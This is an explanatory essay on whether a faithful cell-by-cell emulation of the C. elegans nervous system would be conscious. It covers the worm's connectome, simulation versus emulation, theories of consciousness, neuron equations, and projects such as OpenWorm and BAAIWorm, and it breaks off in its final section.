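# Would a faithful cell-by-cell simulation of a worm's nervous system be conscious?

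## The worm, its simulation and what is being asked

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. It lives in damp soil and rotting vegetation, feeds on bacteria and dies after about two weeks. Most individuals are hermaphrodites. According to Simon Fraser University, the adult hermaphrodite has 959 cells, 302 of them neurons. Biologists have mapped those neurons more completely than those of any other animal, so people who hope to copy a whole animal in software usually name this one first. The best-known attempt, a community project called OpenWorm, began in 2011 and is still unfinished.

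Suppose somebody finishes a program that reproduces what the worm's nervous system does, cell by cell. Would the program, or the machine running it, experience anything? People who agree about the worm and the computer can still give opposite answers, because they disagree about what consciousness depends on.

### The animal and its wiring diagram

About 185 of the 302 neurons sit in the nerve ring, a loop of nerve tissue in the head. The philosopher Jonathan Birch reports in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that researchers have grown comfortable calling this ring a brain. Twenty other neurons form their own nervous system in the pharynx, the muscular tube through which the worm feeds. Most of the rest lie along the underside of the body and in the tail.

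The worm does a good deal with this equipment. It crawls forwards and backwards, climbs towards attractive chemicals, seeks out a preferred temperature and retreats from a light touch. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of attempts to copy nervous systems in software, add sleep-like states and learning: a worm comes to favour smells that it has met together with food and to avoid those it has met together with harm. (They count 300 neurons; 302 is the usual figure.)

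White, Southgate and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). They cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre, mostly by hand, across some 8,000 prints. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. Another 2,000 junctions link neurons to muscles. Emmons, in *The beginning of connectomics*, credits them with the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal. A map of which neurons connect to which is now called a connectome. The paper's alternative title was "The Mind of a Worm", but we cannot tell from a list of junctions whether the worm has a mind.

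White and colleagues pieced the map together from several worms, using a male for one stretch of the body that they had not reconstructed in a hermaphrodite. They could combine animals because the layout of cells hardly varies from worm to worm, though later studies did find differences in some synapses, even between genetically identical worms. A simulation built from such data would therefore copy a typical *C. elegans* rather than one that once lived. That is probably good enough here, since if worms have experiences at all, a typical worm presumably has them.

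*C. elegans* became the standard test case because it has a small nervous system and biologists have studied it in detail for decades. Small size alone would not have been enough. Zanichelli and colleagues mention another animal, *Intoshia variabili*, that has only four to six neurons, and nobody has built a research programme around copying it. In *C. elegans*, biologists have traced every cell in the body back to the fertilised egg, catalogued mutants with odd behaviour, and assembled about ten separate connectome datasets. They can also test a model's predictions by switching on chosen neurons with light in a living worm and watching how the others respond. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which describes a worm model on a chip with brain-inspired circuitry, gives a similar reason for the choice, that small nervous systems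 are easier to map, simulate and compare with experiments. The human brain, with close to 100 billion neurons, cannot yet be mapped or simulated in this way.

### Experience, feeling and intelligence

A system is conscious, or has experience, in the sense meant here if there is "something it is like" to be that system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and Birch grants that it points to consciousness more than it defines it. Smelling coffee and hearing a loud noise feel like something, for example, whereas the body makes red blood cells without any experience of doing so. More detailed definitions tend to assume a theory that only some researchers accept. A worm would not need self-awareness, reflection or language to be conscious in this sense.

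Sentience is narrower than consciousness. Birch uses the word for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The two words are worth keeping apart because a creature could be conscious without being sentient. If its only experience were a steady patch of blue, which it neither liked nor minded, it would be hard to see how anyone could make it suffer.

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but here it means the ability to learn, solve problems and adjust behaviour in pursuit of goals. A system can be intelligent without being sentient, and vice versa. Birch thinks large language models are heading towards versatile intelligence but are not serious candidates for sentience. By contrast, a complete emulation of an insect's brain could conceivably feel something like pain while failing every test that relies on language.

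Intelligence in this sense is a matter of performance, so the copied worm has the living worm's intelligence if it learns to approach a smell after the same training and copes equally well when conditions change. Its performance alone doesn't show that it has experiences. Two systems might perform identically while only one of them felt anything, or at least it would take an argument to rule that out.

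### Copying results and copying causes

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report on what it would take to copy a human brain in software, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a modern machine run programs written for an old one by imitating the old machine's inner workings.

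They also give a formal version. Let the original have a state $x(t)$, which changes by a rule $f$ as inputs $I$ arrive, and let a function $g$ turn the state into outputs $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

The model has its own state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when started from nearly the same state and given the same inputs. It emulates the original if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model whose internal dynamics are wrong but whose output function still produces the right outputs.

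Requiring a simulation to match a nervous system's behavior exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error stay below the noise in the real system. A good copy of a worm would then do something the worm might well have done, but not necessarily exactly what it did.

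Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the real memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so many different mechanisms could fit the same text.

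In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the *C. elegans* connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked very much like a fly. Since worms have no legs, the realism cannot have come from the worm's wiring; in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the trained network supplied a very flexible $G$. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the animal does. Tuthill and colleagues built the model as a warning and call it biologically meaningless.

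Zanichelli and colleagues separate the question of whether a model is an emulation from how faithful it is, since a model can have the right kind of parts and still get their behaviour wrong. A faithful emulation of the worm matches the living animal's internal activity, behaviour, learning and responses to disturbance. The phrase "faithful cell-by-cell simulation" uses "simulation" loosely, because what it describes is strictly an emulation.

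### How much detail

"Cell by cell" describes the level of detail at which an emulation copies its original. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven such levels. The coarsest are models built from whole mental functions or brain regions. Level 4 has individual neurons that fire, and level 5 adds the voltages and ion channels in their membranes. Finer levels cover the chemicals of metabolism, then proteins, then single molecules, down to quantum interactions at level 11. Most of the experts they polled at a 2007 workshop guessed that copying a human brain would need a level between 4 and 6. Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to fire in the all-or-nothing way that level 4 assumes. Many appear to pass on smoothly varying voltages, so even a basic cell-by-cell copy would need some of the detail from level 5.

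Emulating a nervous system relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level, the finer detail stops making a difference to what happens above it. One can predict a computer's logical operations without following the electric currents in its circuits, which is why software emulators work. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so no coarse model can track the flow. If nervous systems turned out to be like turbulence at the scale of cells, no amount of tuning could make a cell-by-cell model of the worm an emulation.

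Experiments can show how much detail a simulation needs to reproduce behaviour, but the same amount may not be enough for experience. Birch accepts that sentience might depend on events at a smaller scale than behaviour does. Even people who think of the mind as a kind of program have to decide how much detail experience requires. The essay *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* separates two claims about simulating a human brain: that a simulation perfect down to the atom would have the brain's experience, and that a coarser one, light enough to run on an ordinary computer, would too. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second, and a cell-by-cell simulation of a worm is of the coarser kind.

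Neither engineering survey tries to settle this. Sandberg and Bostrom list a separate criterion of success, "mind emulation", for a copy that has the same kind of experiences as the original, but then set it aside. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out.

### Two questions and four answers

Asking whether the copy would be conscious means asking whether the living worm is conscious and, if it is, whether the copy would be too. Specialists disagree about the worm. Birch thinks that nobody can yet rule out sentience, while *Neurobiological emergentism* places the worm among "presentient" animals, a stage short of sentience. The question about the copy would be the same for a mouse or a human.

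Someone who says that a simulated worm obviously feels nothing may believe that worms feel nothing or that software feels nothing, and only the second belief would also apply to a simulated mouse. Or they may think that the particular simulation is a poor copy. In September 2026, after a new fruit fly connectome came out, people posted videos of "virtual flies" playing computer games, and some viewers worried that somebody was tormenting the flies. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He also found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. That finding does not settle whether a faithful copy would be conscious.

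On the question of inheritance there are three main positions.

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. If this view is correct, a faithful simulation would have whatever experience the worm has, provided it is detailed enough to include the right computation.

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not provide. On this view, a simulation of the worm on an ordinary computer would lack experience, even if the worm had it and the two behaved exactly alike.

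On the remaining view, whether a simulation is conscious depends on the computer's physical causal structure, meaning how its parts act on one another, regardless of the program it runs. Integrated information theory, a well-known version of this view, uses a quantity called Φ ("phi") to measure how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its separate parts. Two computers running the same simulation could therefore differ in whether they are conscious.

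Taken together, the possible verdicts on worm and copy make four combinations.

| Living worm | Faithful copy | How that could be |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Conscious | Experience goes with the organisation that the copy preserves |
| Conscious | Not conscious | Experience needs something that the copy lacks, such as living tissue or a different kind of hardware |
| Not conscious | Not conscious | The worm's nervous system does not produce experience, and the computer adds none |
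| Not conscious | Conscious | The computer has an experience that owes nothing to the worm |

Two of the three positions rule out the last row. For a computational functionalist, the copy carries out the same relevant computation as the worm, so it cannot have an experience that the worm lacks. For a biological naturalist, an ordinary computer has no experience because it is not alive. The row remains possible if consciousness depends on physical structure. A machine whose circuits had the right structure might be conscious while running the worm simulation, and just as conscious while running a payroll program. Its experience would not be the worm's, so one would have to examine the machine, rather than worms, to find it.

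## How a cell-by-cell simulation of the worm is built

A program that copies the worm's nervous system repeats the same short calculation thousands of times for each second of simulated time. It starts with the voltage of every neuron, works out the currents flowing into and out of each cell, and uses them to calculate the voltages a fraction of a millisecond later. A complete worm model also needs muscles for the neurons to drive, a body for the muscles to bend, and surroundings that the body can push against and that affect the senses. Modellers have built each of these pieces at least once, but have found it harder to join them and to find the right numbers to put in them. Zanichelli and colleagues think that ordinary consumer hardware has more than enough computing power.

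### From the connectome to a network

The connectome lists which neurons connect, through what kind of junction and at how many points. *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) describes the scripts, also called c302, that OpenWorm uses to turn this list into a network. A user chooses some or all of the 302 neurons and a level of detail, and the scripts write out a model that standard neuroscience software can run. By default, a connection's strength is a baseline value multiplied by the number of contacts between the two cells. In the example network for the pharynx, each contact adds 0.01 nanosiemens (nS) of conductance, a measure of how easily current flows, so 13 contacts give 0.13 nS.

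The list of contacts does not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Gleeson and colleagues assume that neurons releasing the transmitter GABA inhibit their targets and that all other neurons excite them. They call this assumption a first approximation.

The simulation comes in four levels of detail, because nobody knew how much detail the worm's behaviour would require. At level A, a neuron's voltage rises with input and leaks away without it, and when it crosses a threshold, the program counts a spike and resets the cell. Level B adds a running measure of each cell's activity and lets current pass directly between cells through gap junctions. Level C gives the cells ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane. Level D also divides each cell into compartments, so that the voltage can vary along a nerve fibre.

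### The equations for a neuron and its connections

A neuron's membrane stores electric charge, and its voltage changes whenever the currents in and out fail to balance. At level C the whole cell has a single voltage. The standard equation for neuron $i$ is

$$C\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i-E_L) - I_i^{\text{ion}} - I_i^{\text{chem}} - I_i^{\text{gap}} + I_i^{\text{ext}}.$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage inside the cell relative to the outside, $t$ is time, and $C$ is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per unit of voltage. The leak conductance $g_L$ is how easily current flows through channels that are always open, and $E_L$ is the voltage at which this current is zero. With no other currents, the cell settles at $E_L$. The next three terms are the currents through voltage-sensitive ion channels, chemical synapses and gap junctions, counted as positive when they flow out of the cell.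 The last term, $I_i^{\text{ext}}$, is current entering from outside the network, such as sensory input or a pulse the modeller injects.

For the voltage-sensitive channels, modellers usually follow the scheme that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952:

$$I_i^{\text{ion}} = \sum_c g_c\,m_c^{\,p_c}h_c\,(V_i-E_c), \qquad \frac{dm_c}{dt}=\frac{m_c^{\infty}(V_i)-m_c}{\tau_c(V_i)}.$$

For each channel type $c$, $g_c$ is the conductance when every channel is open, and $E_c$ is the voltage at which the current changes direction. The variables $m_c$ and $h_c$ range from 0 to 1, with $m_c$ rising as channels open and $h_c$ falling as they shut themselves off. The exponent $p_c$ sets how sharply the current depends on $m_c$. The second equation moves $m_c$ towards $m_c^{\infty}$, its steady value at the present voltage, at a rate set by the time constant $\tau_c$. An equation of the same form governs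 $h_c$.

A simple model of a chemical synapse that transmits continuously is

$$I_i^{\text{chem}} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\bar g\,s(V_j)\,(V_i-E_{ij}), \qquad s(V_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_j-V_{1/2})/k}}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of contacts from neuron $j$ onto neuron $i$, and $\bar g$ is the maximum conductance of one contact. The function $s$ gives the fraction of that maximum in use, which depends on the sending cell's voltage. The fraction is one half at $V_{1/2}$, and $k$ sets how gradually it rises with voltage. $E_{ij}$ is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the receiving cell. It is well above the resting voltage if the synapse excites and usually below it if the synapse inhibits. More detailed versions give $s$ a time lag.

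An electrical synapse, or gap junction, is simpler:

$$I_i^{\text{gap}} = \sum_j q_{ij}\,g_e\,(V_i-V_j),$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the number of gap junctions between the two cells and $g_e$ is the conductance of each. Whatever current leaves one cell enters the other, so each pulls the other's voltage towards its own.

Suppose neuron A makes ten chemical contacts onto neuron B, and five gap junctions connect the two cells. Each contact and each junction has a conductance of 0.01 nS. The remaining values are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Both cells have $C=2$ picofarads (pF), $g_L=0.1$ nS, $E_L=-40$ millivolts (mV) and no voltage-sensitive channels. The synapse is excitatory, with $E_{BA}=0$ mV, $V_{1/2}=-20$ mV and $k=5$ mV. B starts at its resting voltage of −40 mV. A starts at −20 mV, so $s=0.5$, and receives 4 picoamperes (pA) from a sense organ.

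For B, the leak current is zero, and the other two are

$$I_B^{\text{chem}} = 10\times0.01\times0.5\times(-40-0) = -2\ \text{pA},$$

$$I_B^{\text{gap}} = 5\times0.01\times(-40-(-20)) = -1\ \text{pA}.$$

Both are negative, so 3 pA flows into B, and its voltage rises at $3/2 = 1.5$ mV per millisecond. A gains 4 pA from the sense organ and loses 2 pA through its leak and 1 pA through the gap junctions, so its voltage rises at $1/2 = 0.5$ mV per millisecond. After a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, B is at −39.85 mV and A is at −19.95 mV. The program then repeats the calculation from the new voltages. The synapse is now slightly more active, with $s$ at about 0.5025, and B has begun to leak. One simulated second takes 10,000 of these steps, each covering every cell in the network.

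### Graded signals

In most models of vertebrate brains, by contrast, a chemical synapse stays closed until the sending cell crosses a threshold and fires, and then it opens briefly. If A needed to reach 0 mV to fire, its chemical synapse would have stayed closed in the example, and B's voltage would have risen by 0.05 mV through the gap junctions instead of by 0.15 mV.

Many of the worm's neurons pass on smoothly varying voltages, so Gleeson and colleagues consider a continuously transmitting synapse the better approximation, and they added variants of levels C and D that use it. Besides changing the formula for $s$, this choice makes the simulation more sensitive to small voltage errors. Such an error often makes no difference in a spiking network, because the cell stays on the same side of its threshold, but in a graded network it changes what every connected cell receives. A modeller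 therefore needs good values for each neuron's resting voltage and the steepness of its synapses, which the connectome does not provide.

But one rule will not fit every cell. The AWA neurons, which detect smells, fire all-or-none spikes driven by calcium, according to work cited in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025).

### Muscles, body and surroundings

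*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the remaining steps, from motor neurons to muscle contraction. Motor neurons change the voltage of the muscle cells along the body wall, which c302 computes much as it does for neurons. Electrical activity in a muscle raises its internal calcium. The program passes the calcium levels to a second program, Sibernetic, which converts them into forces that shorten the simulated muscles.

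Sibernetic represents the worm and the liquid around it as particles, about 100,000 according to OpenWorm's modelling roadmap (2026). At each step it estimates the density around every particle from the particles nearby, adjusts the pressures until the liquid keeps nearly the same volume, and moves the particles. The worm advances because its bending body pushes against its surroundings, which can be a liquid or a gel.

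A living worm also senses its own body bending and the smells around it changing as it moves. To reproduce this, a program has to convert stretch, pressure or chemical concentration into the current $I^{\text{ext}}$ of the right sensory neurons. Modellers call the result a closed loop. OpenWorm's simulation runs only from neurons to body, so its worm cannot react to a tap on the dish. Sarma and colleagues were working on the path from body back to neurons in 2018, and the 2026 roadmap still lists it as future work.

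Other groups did build return paths. *Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) simulates 279 neurons and lets external forces on the body alter the neural activity. Si elegans, a European project, set out to give each of the 302 neurons its own reprogrammable chip, with light carrying signals between the chips. *Modeling Behavioral Experiment Interaction and Environmental Stimuli for a Synthetic C. elegans* (Mujika, Leškovský and colleagues, 2017) models a wide range of stimuli for the project's virtual worm, whereas earlier efforts had mostly handled one kind at a time.

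### Models before OpenWorm

The first models simulated much less than a whole nervous system. In 1991 Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös (a physicist, not the mathematician of that name) published a biophysical model of how the worm crawls, which the magazine Asterisk treats as the start of the field. In the late 1990s a group at the University of Oregon planned to simulate the whole body and every neuron, but ended up with something smaller. Petrushin, Ferrara and Blau recount in *Past and Recent Endeavours to Simulate Caenorhabditis elegans* that the group found simple rules by which the worm could compute whether a chemical was getting stronger or weaker, and adapted these rules to steer a robot by light.

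Researchers at Hiroshima and Osaka universities began the Virtual C. elegans project in 2004. They set out to simulate a worm that would back away from a poke on the head, and succeeded. They modelled the circuits for motor control together with a moving body. Nobody had measured the strengths of the connections, so they chose them with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of numbers, keeps the best and recombines them until the output is good enough. OpenWorm, in its history of the field, calls the result biologically unrealistic.

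The algorithm rewarded only a correct response to a poke. Many different sets of connection strengths could produce that response, so the model may be a simulation in the strict sense and not an emulation. The same may be true of any later model whose builders tuned unknown connection strengths until the simulated worm moved properly.

### OpenWorm and Nemaload

OpenWorm began with a tweet on 1 January 2010, in which the software engineer Giovanni Idili announced a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, then a doctoral student in San Diego, took up the idea, and the two started the project with a few others in early 2011. Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin joined within weeks. They had been building a simulated worm in Russia, Palyanov since 2007 and Khayrulin since 2010. By 2018 more than 90 volunteers in 16 countries had contributed, with no central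 source of funding.

The project builds its simulation up from ion channels, in separate modules that contributors can replace as better data arrive. Biologists had recorded directly from only a small minority of the worm's channel types, so Sarma and colleagues planned to use measurements of related channels in other species for the rest. In 2018 a prototype could already simulate the steps from neurons to body movement, but they judged its level of detail "inadequate for biological research".

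Gleeson and colleagues' simulation of forward crawling shows how much a modeller may have to put in by hand. They simulated 39 neurons and the body-wall muscles for five seconds, and waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm. But the rhythm came from current they injected into the first motor neurons and the head muscles. They also kept a pair of command neurons switched on, guessed whether several synapses excite or inhibit, gave every connection the same strength, and added links to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending. The simulation is evidence that a circuit like this can pass a wave along, given those assumptions, but it doesn't show how the worm starts one.

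The same caution applies to films of the simulated body. In a conference poster, OpenWorm (2023) presented a simulated worm crawling at 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres per second, about the speed of a real one, but the project had generated the muscle contractions from travelling sine waves, without using any simulated neurons.

David Dalrymple started Nemaload, short for "nematode upload", in 2011 to learn from living worms how each neuron affects the others, whereas OpenWorm worked mainly from anatomy and published measurements. Petrushin and colleagues list four stages: breeding worms whose neurons show their activity through light and respond to light, recording that activity in freely moving animals, stimulating the neurons one at a time, and building a model from the results. In 2011 Dalrymple wrote of being "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, and it was still open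 then. Nemaload ended in 2012 according to Asterisk and in October 2013 according to OpenWorm, years before anyone could have completed the last stage, because the methods for recording from a whole moving worm were still immature.

### The Lego robot

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's founders, posted a video of a Lego robot that ran a simplified model of the worm's network. Smithsonian magazine's *We’ve Put a Worm’s Mind in a Lego Robot’s Body* reports that a sonar sensor replaced the neurons in the worm's nose. Motors on the robot's left and right corresponded to the motor neurons along each side of the worm's body. The robot also had front and rear touch sensors and a food sensor. The article does not identify individual neurons.

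Stimulating the robot's nose sensor stopped it moving forward, and stimulating its food sensor made it move forward. Touching the front and rear sensors made it go forward and back "accordingly", though it is unclear which touch caused which movement. A living worm backs away from a touch at the front and moves forward from a touch at the rear.

Somebody decided which sensor would feed which part of the robot's network, which cells would turn which wheel and how much input would make a model neuron fire. So it is true only in a narrow sense that nobody had programmed the robot with instructions for how to behave, which is what impressed Smithsonian magazine. A machine with two driven wheels can also do only a few things, so a handful of sensible-looking responses needs little explanation. A useful check would be to scramble the connections, keep everything else the same and see whether the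 robot still stopped at obstacles. Without such a comparison, the video shows that a network based on the worm's wiring can drive a simple robot. It is very weak evidence that the network works as the worm's does, and it gives no separate reason to think that the robot felt anything.

(OpenWorm has a second robot, which people sometimes confuse with this one. It has nine 3D-printed segments on unpowered wheels and moves by bending like a snake.)

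### BAAIWorm

The most complete published attempt to put all the pieces together is BAAIWorm (2024), by Zhao and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere. They reused cell shapes and other parts from OpenWorm, and made the simulated worm's movement change what it senses. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an announcement from Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a cycle that starts with a gradient of food. The concentration at the worm's position feeds into the sensory neurons, the network drives the muscles, and the worm moves to a place where the concentration is different. It approaches the food in a zigzag.

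Zanichelli and colleagues describe the simulation that Zhao and colleagues built. Its network has 136 neurons, though the university's announcement refers to all 302. Zhao and colleagues divided each cell into compartments less than two micrometres long and used 14 types of ion channel. They checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and set the values for the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles. To save computing time, they calculated thrust and drag only at the body's surface and did not simulate the liquid, so the worm can move in real time at 30 frames per second.

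They still had to find the connection strengths by optimisation. The program adjusted the synapses until the simulation came close to matching a table of correlations, which showed which neurons in living worms tend to be active together. What biologists know about each neuron's transmitter did not constrain these adjustments. The final mean squared error was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlations are a better target than a correct response to a poke, because they concern activity inside the network. But neurons can be active together for several reasons, such as a direct connection or a shared input, so a good match does not identify the worm's own mechanism.

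When Zhao and colleagues removed the nerve fibres, the synapses or the gap junctions from the model, its overall activity broke down and it moved forward less well. The simulated wiring therefore contributes to the movement, although damage on that scale would probably disrupt most models. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a full digital twin, and contrasts it with a fly model that covers the whole brain but uses much simpler cells.

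### OpenWorm in 2025 and 2026

OpenWorm is still active. Its news page lists recent work, including a toolbox for comparing connectome datasets, which c302 can now use directly, and a prototype that uses large language models to check worm models. The simulation itself has changed less. According to the roadmap of February 2026, it has 302 electrically identical neurons with graded synapses, 95 muscles and the one-way link to the body. The neurons differ in their positions and connections, and their ion channels are modelled on recordings from worm muscle.

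The standard run simulates 15 milliseconds of the worm's movement. OpenWorm states that the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15 per cent of those of living worms. The same document lists automated validation as missing and describes the toolbox for comparing movements as broken. A crawling worm takes about a second or more to complete one body wave, so a 15-millisecond run is too short to establish the frequency. If the 15 per cent figure is right, it must come from longer runs. The software can produce these, as an earlier release included a film of five simulated seconds.

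The roadmap sets targets for most of what is missing. OpenWorm planned to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes by September 2026, and to add touch, other senses and the slower chemical signals between neurons by December 2026. The pharynx, the intestine and the egg-laying system were to follow by June 2027. A simulation of all 959 cells has no date. OpenWorm is a volunteer project with little money. In May 2026 John White, who led the mapping of the original connectome, gave it his share of the Wiley Prize. Larson (2026), in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, called this the largest single gift in the organisation's history and said it would pay for an update to the online worm browser and for students to travel to conferences.

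## What existing models leave out, and when a copy would be faithful

Everyone who has modelled the worm's nervous system has had to supply numbers that its wiring diagram does not contain. OpenWorm gave all 302 neurons the same electrical properties, and the BAAIWorm team used an optimiser to choose values for the synapses. Experiments since 2023 suggest that the diagram omits much more than fine detail, so these shortcuts could make a model substantially less accurate. They also suggest that some signals between the worm's neurons do not travel along the wiring.

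### What the connectome does not contain

An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet and roughly how large the junction is, but not how strongly or how quickly one cell affects the other. Modellers, including those at OpenWorm, usually estimate the strength from the number of contacts and use the transmitter to infer whether the synapse excites or inhibits.

Both estimates can be wrong. OpenWorm's rule that only GABA inhibits fails for the neuron SAADL, which releases acetylcholine. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that stimulating SAADL reduced activity in its partner OLLR, probably because acetylcholine opens a chloride channel in OLLR. Another neuron, AFD, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but overall it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide (a short protein-like molecule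 that neurons use as a signal).

A connectome also records the nervous system at only one moment. As an animal learns, its synapses change strength and its neurons change how readily they respond, so a model with fixed values for both can't learn. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, according to studies that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. This complicates combining measurements from many worms, because averaging two sets of connection strengths that each work might produce a set that doesn't.

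The neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cornelia Bargmann warned in 2013 that nobody could work out the dynamics of even two neurons from the wiring diagram without also knowing the strengths and timing of the connections and the properties of the cells. *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) quotes this warning.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its neural activity. They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and also contain a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, as it does in an active neuron. Coloured markers let them tell the neurons apart. They held each worm still under a microscope, activated a single neuron with a focused laser every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons in the head for up to 40 minutes.

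The experiments on 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, counting A to B and B to A separately. In 1,310 of them, or 6 per cent, stimulating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram passed more often than other pairs, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs passed a separate test for having no effect on each other.

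They then ran a simulation based on the connectome, stimulated the same neurons in it, and compared its responses with the real ones. Their measure of agreement was

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_k (y_k-\hat y_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_k$ is the measured response of pair $k$, $\hat y_k$ is the response that the simulation predicts after rescaling, and $\bar y$ is the average measured response. A perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so one would have done better by ignoring the wiring and guessing the average every time. The wiring was not useless, since pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to have larger ones. It just predicted the sizes badly.

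To test whether the simulation only had the wrong connection strengths and signs, Randi and colleagues fitted these to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but stayed poor. This suggests that unknown strengths are only part of the problem, although errors in the simulation's assumptions about timing could also lower the score. The wired pairs with no measurable effect are better evidence in this respect, because finding them required no simulation.

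The worms were also not quite normal. After the drug treatment required for the experiment, this strain crawls at about 0.02 millimetres per second, against 0.15 for ordinary worms. The responses of a given pair of neurons also varied between trials, sometimes even in sign, so some of the mismatch must be noise. But the measured responses predicted which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms of a different strain, and did so better than either the synapse counts or the simulation. This suggests that the atlas is not mostly an artefact of sick worms and noisy recordings.

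### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons can also signal to cells they do not touch by releasing substances that drift through the surrounding fluid to receptors on those cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing the packets that carry neuropeptides and some other signals. In the mutants, a smaller share of neuron pairs affected each other, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. Fifty-three pairs showed an effect in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate only through such drifting signals.

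The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three other types of neuron would not respond to it. These neurons responded strongly in ordinary worms, but their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

Neuropeptides can act quickly, although neuroscientists have often thought of them as slow influences that a modeller might add later as a background setting. The signals between the 53 pairs travelled about as fast as the rest, and some signals of this type took less than a second. A model without them lacks part of the worm's moment-to-moment activity.

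Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped the routes that such signals could take. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of neuropeptide and receptor, which found 461 in which the peptide activates the receptor. They kept only those in which the receptor responds to low concentrations of the peptide, which left 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. They then looked up which neurons use each gene, and drew a connection wherever one neuron makes the peptide, another makes its receptor, and both have fibres in the same nerve bundle.

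The resulting network contains 34 per cent of all possible connections between neurons, or 44 per cent if peptides can travel anywhere within the same region of the body, compared with 2.5 per cent for the network of chemical synapses. Only about 5 per cent of the neuron pairs in the narrower peptide network also share a chemical synapse. The CAN neurons, a pair of cells with no chemical synapses, have many peptide connections.

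These figures describe possible routes, not observed signals. A neuron may make a receptor that its peptide seldom reaches in sufficient quantity, and the gap between 34 per cent and the 6 per cent that Randi and colleagues found suggests many routes are weak, slow or active only in certain states. But the map also leaves out any receptor whose peptide nobody has identified. A modeller cannot simply add the peptide network as extra wires, because each pairing needs its own values for release, spread, breakdown and effect on the receiving cell, and nobody has measured most of them. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

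### Two signals in one neuron

Most models also treat a neuron as a single unit with one voltage, which is too simple for at least one of the worm's neurons. RIA, which has a left and a right copy, combines the position of the head with information about smells. *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Ouellette, Desrochers and colleagues, 2018) describes how.

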